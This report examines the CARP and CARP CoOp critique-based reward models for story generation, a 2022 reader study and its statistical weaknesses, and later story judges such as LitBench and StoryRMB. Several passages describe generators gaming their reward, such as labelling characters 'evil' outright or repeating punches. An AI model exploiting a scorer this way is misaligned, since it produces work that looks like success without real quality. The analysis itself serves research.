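The sample stories look better. None of the five "evil" stories from the generator trained on this model uses the word "evil". Three have a main character who does real harm, such as Lady Pember, who goes to jail for armed robbery, frames her accomplice and shoots him. The other two are about a neighbor stepping out from behind a bush and a dog that dislikes toast. The ten "good" stories include no homeless men, and their subjects range from a granddaughter's hand to a puppet show, though several have little to do with goodness.

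### From any critique to a fixed list

CARP CoOp accepts only the categories it was trained on, whereas the original CARP accepts any critique a person can write. A CARP CoOp user can ask for a story with fighting but can't ask to avoid one that "kind of drags on." Of the six topics the team chose, five concern what a story is about and one, imagery, concerns how it is written. None concerns the story's quality, although "info-dump" and "abrupt transition" were among the clusters the team could have used.

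Castricato and colleagues reply that adding a category takes little work. They write in their introduction that a couple of hundred examples are enough, but both of their models used 1,000 per label. That is still a small number, and they needed no human annotators for the alignment labels. They also expect that training on all 91 clusters would rarely hurt, because the clusters are "distinct enough", although they had themselves merged some and dropped others as ambiguous. They acknowledge that the six topics were among the best separated and call their results an "upper-bound" of sorts.

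The repaired reward also didn't end repetition. All eight of the printed "fighting" stories from the generator trained on CARP CoOp contain "punched" or "swung", and in four of them somebody punches the narrator. Only one of the eight default CARP stories uses either word. The default CARP stories are more varied but less faithful to the request. Four involve the police, and one is about a car that spins off the road in the rain.

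A story full of punches is clearly about fighting, so this isn't exploitation in the way that announcing an evil clown is. But one of the eight stories suggests that the generator had partly learned to produce things associated with the word "fighting". It begins with people who "swung the ax, missing the tree", and most of the action is a branch falling near a horse. CARP CoOp has to divide every story among its six topics, and swinging an ax is closer to fighting than to music or religion.

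The imagery sample in the main text has a similar flaw. It vividly describes a tentacled creature "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness", but "criseness" isn't a word. According to the paper, the generator never saw the Story-Critique texts and learned to write more elaborately than ROCStories purely from the scores. Each story is scored separately, so the generator isn't penalized for repeating an event, such as a punch in the face, from one story to the next.

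## Whether readers got the stories they wanted: the 2022 study and later story judges

In 2022, Castricato and colleagues tested whether readers could recognize the requested criterion in a generated story. Most later work on judging stories is about preference instead.

### The participant study

The team recruited 25 people through Prolific, which had also supplied readers for the 2021 test of CARP. Each person read 44 short segments, drawn at random from the output of 36 story generators, and chose the label that best described each one. For some segments the labels were topics (family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting), and for others they were kinds of main character (good, neutral and evil). The team kept the two sets of labels apart because stories about good characters often center on family and stories about bad ones often involve accidents. The task took 18 minutes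 on average, or about 25 seconds per segment.

The 36 generators covered nine criteria and four methods. Two of the methods trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, one with default CARP as the reward and the other with CARP CoOp. The other two were competing methods that needed no reinforcement learning.

The first competing method, GeDi, uses a second model to steer the generator as it writes. The second model estimates how well each possible next word fits the requested topic, and GeDi raises the probabilities of the words that fit. For example, if the requested topic is religion, "church" becomes more likely after "she walked into the". The team applied GeDi to the same size of GPT-2 as it had used with CARP.

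The second comparison model was GPT-NeoX-20B, an EleutherAI language model with 20 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the GPT-2 model. Its prompt consisted of the criterion and an opening sentence.

The table gives the share of judgments in which a reader picked the label that the generator had aimed for.

| Method | Topics | Character alignment |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 0.371 | 0.561 |
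| Prompted GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.489 | 0.460 |
| Default CARP | 0.533 | 0.506 |
| CARP CoOp | 0.615 | 0.675 |
| Guessing | 0.167 | 0.333 |

CARP CoOp came first on both lists. Its raw score was higher on alignment because that list is shorter and so easier to guess from. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score, it reached 0.54 on topics and 0.51 on alignment.

The chance of guessing a topic correctly was calculated for six labels. In a caption, Castricato and colleagues mention two more, romance and horror, for which they had no CARP CoOp model. If readers could also choose these, guessing would succeed only 12.5% of the time, and the other methods' averages might include two topics missing from CARP CoOp's.

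CARP CoOp beat NeoX on every topic except religion, where NeoX did better. It matched or beat NeoX on all three alignments. GeDi did worst on topics that involve action.

Readers' average agreement was 0.74. It was lower for GeDi's stories (0.62) and for stories meant to have strong imagery (0.58). Imagery is an awkward label in a list of topics, since a vividly described fight fits two of them. The team doesn't define its measure of agreement. If it means that two readers of the same segment chose the same label 74% of the time, then readers matched each other more often than they matched the requested label, because no method scored above 0.675. Some of the stories that missed the request would then be clearly about something else. But the 1,100 judgments covered about 720 segments, so most segments had only one or two readers, if any.

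### How fair and how certain the comparison is

NeoX was a weaker baseline than its size suggests. It was trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, and its output sometimes strayed from the task. One of its "neutral" stories turns into a reading test with options from A to E. The result therefore resembles OpenAI's finding that people preferred the output of a small InstructGPT model to that of a much larger model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

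GeDi was at a disadvantage in the topic test, because the team used a ready-made version that had not been trained on some of the topics. For alignment, the team trained GeDi on the same labelled stories as CARP CoOp, so that test was fairer. In it, GeDi beat both NeoX and default CARP.

The topic test also suited CARP CoOp particularly well. The model's training reward was the probability of the requested topic among six, and readers chose from the same six, so training had favored stories whose topic was easy to tell apart from the other five. Default CARP scored a story only against the requested criterion, and NeoX's prompt, as the team describes it, also included only that criterion.

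The study was small. If the random draw spread the 1,100 judgments evenly, each generator received about 31, and each method received about 183 on topics and 92 on alignment. The next table gives CARP CoOp's leads in standard errors, the usual unit for chance variation, based on these counts. A lead of less than about two standard errors could easily be luck.

| CARP CoOp's lead over | Topics | Character alignment |
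|---|---|---|
| Default CARP | 0.082 (1.6 standard errors) | 0.169 (2.4) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.126 (2.4) | 0.215 (3.0) |
| GeDi | 0.244 (4.8) | 0.114 (1.6) |

This rough calculation treats every judgment as independent, but each reader made 44 of them. The team also describes only one trained generator for each criterion and method, and another training run might have produced a better or worse one. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger.

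The CoOp version's lead over NeoX is fairly convincing on both lists. The evidence that CoOp improved on default CARP is good for alignment but weak for topics. Default CARP led NeoX by less than one standard error on either list, so the study doesn't establish that the unrepaired reward beat the larger model. Results for single topics are weaker still, because with 31 judgments each, two generators could differ by 20 percentage points by chance. The exception for religion may therefore not be real.

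### Recognizing a criterion and liking a story

In Castricato and colleagues' study, participants named the property that a story seemed to have, and the team counted how often they were right. No participant compared two stories or said which one they would rather read. Even so, the team describes its generator in the abstract as "preferred over a LLM 20x as large" and labels the results as the "average selected human preference".

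A story can do well on this test without being enjoyable. Among the samples for imagery, NeoX's story is about someone who opens a jar of pickles and watches a huge bug eat them. CARP CoOp's is the passage about a tentacled creature that includes the invented word "criseness". A reader might well enjoy NeoX's story more but be more likely to label CARP CoOp's as imagery.

Some flaws in the CARP-trained generators' stories even help them on this test. A story that describes a man as evil is easy to label as evil, and one with repeated punches is just as easy to label as fighting. Each reader saw too few of the fighting stories to tire of them.

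The researchers' choice of measure is defensible. They had in mind a user who wants a story that is sad, has a lot of description or has a good main character. If that user asks for a fight and gets a trip to the farmer's market, the story has failed, even if it is charming. If strangers can identify the requested property without knowing the request, that is good evidence that the story has it. In their conclusion, the researchers describe the result more exactly, as "observed conformance to preference".

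If "preference" means what the user requested, the study measured it directly. But a user who requests a fight presumably also wants a good story, and she will like some stories with fights better than others. The study provides no evidence about which ones she would prefer. The participants also hadn't requested the stories they read, so they couldn't say whether a story was what they had hoped for.

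### The limits that the researchers acknowledge

Castricato and colleagues write that CARP can't judge longer stories, because it learned from short pieces and comments on particular passages. It also can't follow advice with several steps, such as a comment that changing one part of a story would require changing another. Nobody can tune it to the taste of an individual editor or reader. This last limitation matters a great deal for predicting which story someone will enjoy, though little for recognizing a fight.

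The six topics were also easy to tell apart. Every method would probably have scored lower on a longer list with more similar topics, such as humor and irony.

They also expect CARP to have the biases of its training data. One sign of this is that it confuses extreme violence with humor. As another example, they write that if most of the training stories about vampires concern cisgender men, the model will poorly handle critiques of a story about a queer, non-binary vampire. They say they could not explore these biases because the Story-Critique Dataset is not public.

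### Judges trained on readers' choices

Later researchers have tested preference more directly by having a judge compare several stories written to the same prompt and decide which is best.

The stories in LitBench come from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. Fein and colleagues paired stories written to the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as better. They built 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the two upvote totals in a pair had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the newer story, because older posts have had more time to collect votes. Winners were still longer than losers in 65% of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length did not predict the winner.

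The best judges they trained agreed with the upvotes on 78% of the test pairs. The best ready-made model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 73%, and guessing would give 50%.

In a second benchmark, StoryRMB, a judge picks the best of four stories, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *StoryAlign* that GPT-4o was the best existing judge, picking correctly in 66.3% of 1,133 sets. Several conventional reward models scored below 25%. Existing judges also did worse when a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the others. The team then trained its own judge, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs, and it scored 75.0%.

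The two percentages aren't comparable, because choosing among four stories is harder than choosing between two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are also old by the end of 2026, so newer models may have narrowed the gap with the specially trained judges.

StoryRMB also gives a rough idea of how much preferences depend on meeting the request. For each set, Xia and colleagues worked out which of five qualities best separated the winner from the losers. Relevance, the quality closest to what the CARP study measured, was decisive in only 136 sets, or 12%. Creativity and coherence were each decisive about twice as often. Most of the stories came from strong language models, which rarely stray far from a prompt, so relevance might matter more in stories from weaker models such as GPT-2.

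Both benchmarks use substitutes for a reader's own preference. A story may get upvotes for a joke, the hour it was posted or its author's reputation, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge. In StoryRMB, four language models scored the stories first. People then checked the rankings and ranked stories themselves only where the models' scores differed widely. A judge can therefore do well on StoryRMB partly by scoring stories as other language models do.

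Fein and colleagues also tested one of their trained judges on new readers. The judge ranked 64 machine-written stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people then compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. They chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time, which is better than chance but a small advantage for the first of 64 stories over the last. On five other writing tests, mostly of edited or machine-written text, the judge's accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%. It had learned something about what one Reddit forum likes, but only part of that carried over to other readers and other writing.

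Even a perfect prediction of the average vote could be a poor guide to one person's taste. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, summarizes work by Garbacea and colleagues on 115 people who had voted on chatbot answers. The researchers ranked the chatbots separately for each voter. On average, these rankings had a correlation of only 0.04 with the ranking from everyone's votes combined, although a different rating method gave 0.43. The votes weren't about fiction, but there is little reason to expect readers to agree more about stories.

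### Judges that write critiques

In a separate line of work, the model writes the critique itself.

Castricato and colleagues cite two early examples from 2022. Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques that help people evaluate a text. They found that even large models may detect a flaw without being able to describe it in a critique. Scheurer and colleagues had a model use written human feedback to improve its answers, then trained it on the improved answers.

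CarperAI created the code library *AutoCrit* in April 2023 and described it as a repository for "critique learning and generation", which makes it sound like the link between CARP and this work. But the README has instructions only for ordinary reward models, which return a number. In its one example, the model scores the statement "This sentence is a lie" at about -1.63, with no explanation. If CarperAI also built a model that wrote critiques, the README doesn't document it.

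Castricato later worked on models that do write out reasons for their choices. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) lists him sixth of nine authors, and not among the four credited as equal contributors. In the paper's main method, a language model reads two answers to a question, writes out its reasoning and picks the better answer. The researchers generate many such pieces of reasoning, then train the model to favor those that led to the answer people preferred over those that led to the other one.

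On questions like those in its training data, this judge was about as accurate as a conventional reward model, at roughly 74%. On a broader benchmark, it scored 81.9%, compared with 78.9% for a version that named its choice without writing any reasoning. Mahan and colleagues also suggest, but don't test, that such judges could represent people with conflicting views because they can model the reasons behind a preference.

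*Generative Reward Models* doesn't mention CARP in its discussion of related work, and the LitBench and StoryAlign papers don't cite CARP. Castricato worked on both CARP and *Generative Reward Models*, but that isn't evidence that one led to the other.

Other researchers had similar success with general questions. The model in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024) writes a critique of a single answer, then uses it to predict a score. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (2025), training a model to produce both critiques and scores raised its accuracy by 3.7% to 7.3%.

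The results for stories are more mixed. Fein and colleagues trained some of their LitBench judges to write reasons before choosing, using explanations by GPT-4.1 as examples. Accuracy fell to 72%, below that of judges that chose without giving reasons. A possible reason, suggested by Joshi, Venkatapathy and colleagues (2025) in *CoKe*, is that a model can learn to write fluent explanations that don't help it rate the story. They had their model list keywords before writing its explanation, and combined the ratings from several lists. Its ratings correlated with people's about twice as strongly as GPT-4's did.

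The judge in *Rewarding Creativity* also writes an analysis first, but the screenwriters whose judgments it learned from had recorded only their choices. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro supply the reasons, and kept about 1,400 explanations whose verdicts matched the screenwriters' choices regardless of which story was shown first. The judge's critiques are therefore a model's account of why a person might have preferred a story, whereas CARP learned from critiques that editors wrote.

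A judge that guesses between two stories will be right half the time, so a correct choice is weak evidence that the critique behind it is sound. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the critiques as well. It uses 12,000 human critiques to train a second model to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. During training, the judge earns a larger reward if it chooses correctly and also covers those points accurately. In one test, the share of correct choices that came with an unreliable critique was 17% with this extra reward, compared with 26% without it.

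The method made less difference to the judges' choices when the texts were stories. The better of the team's two judges reached 69.6% on LitBench. The same model scored 69.3% when trained on choices alone with one standard method, and 66.7% with another. All three scores are well below the 78% reached by judges trained only on LitBench. But the human critiques were comments on AI assistants' answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a judge of fiction could learn from comments on fiction like those that CARP used.
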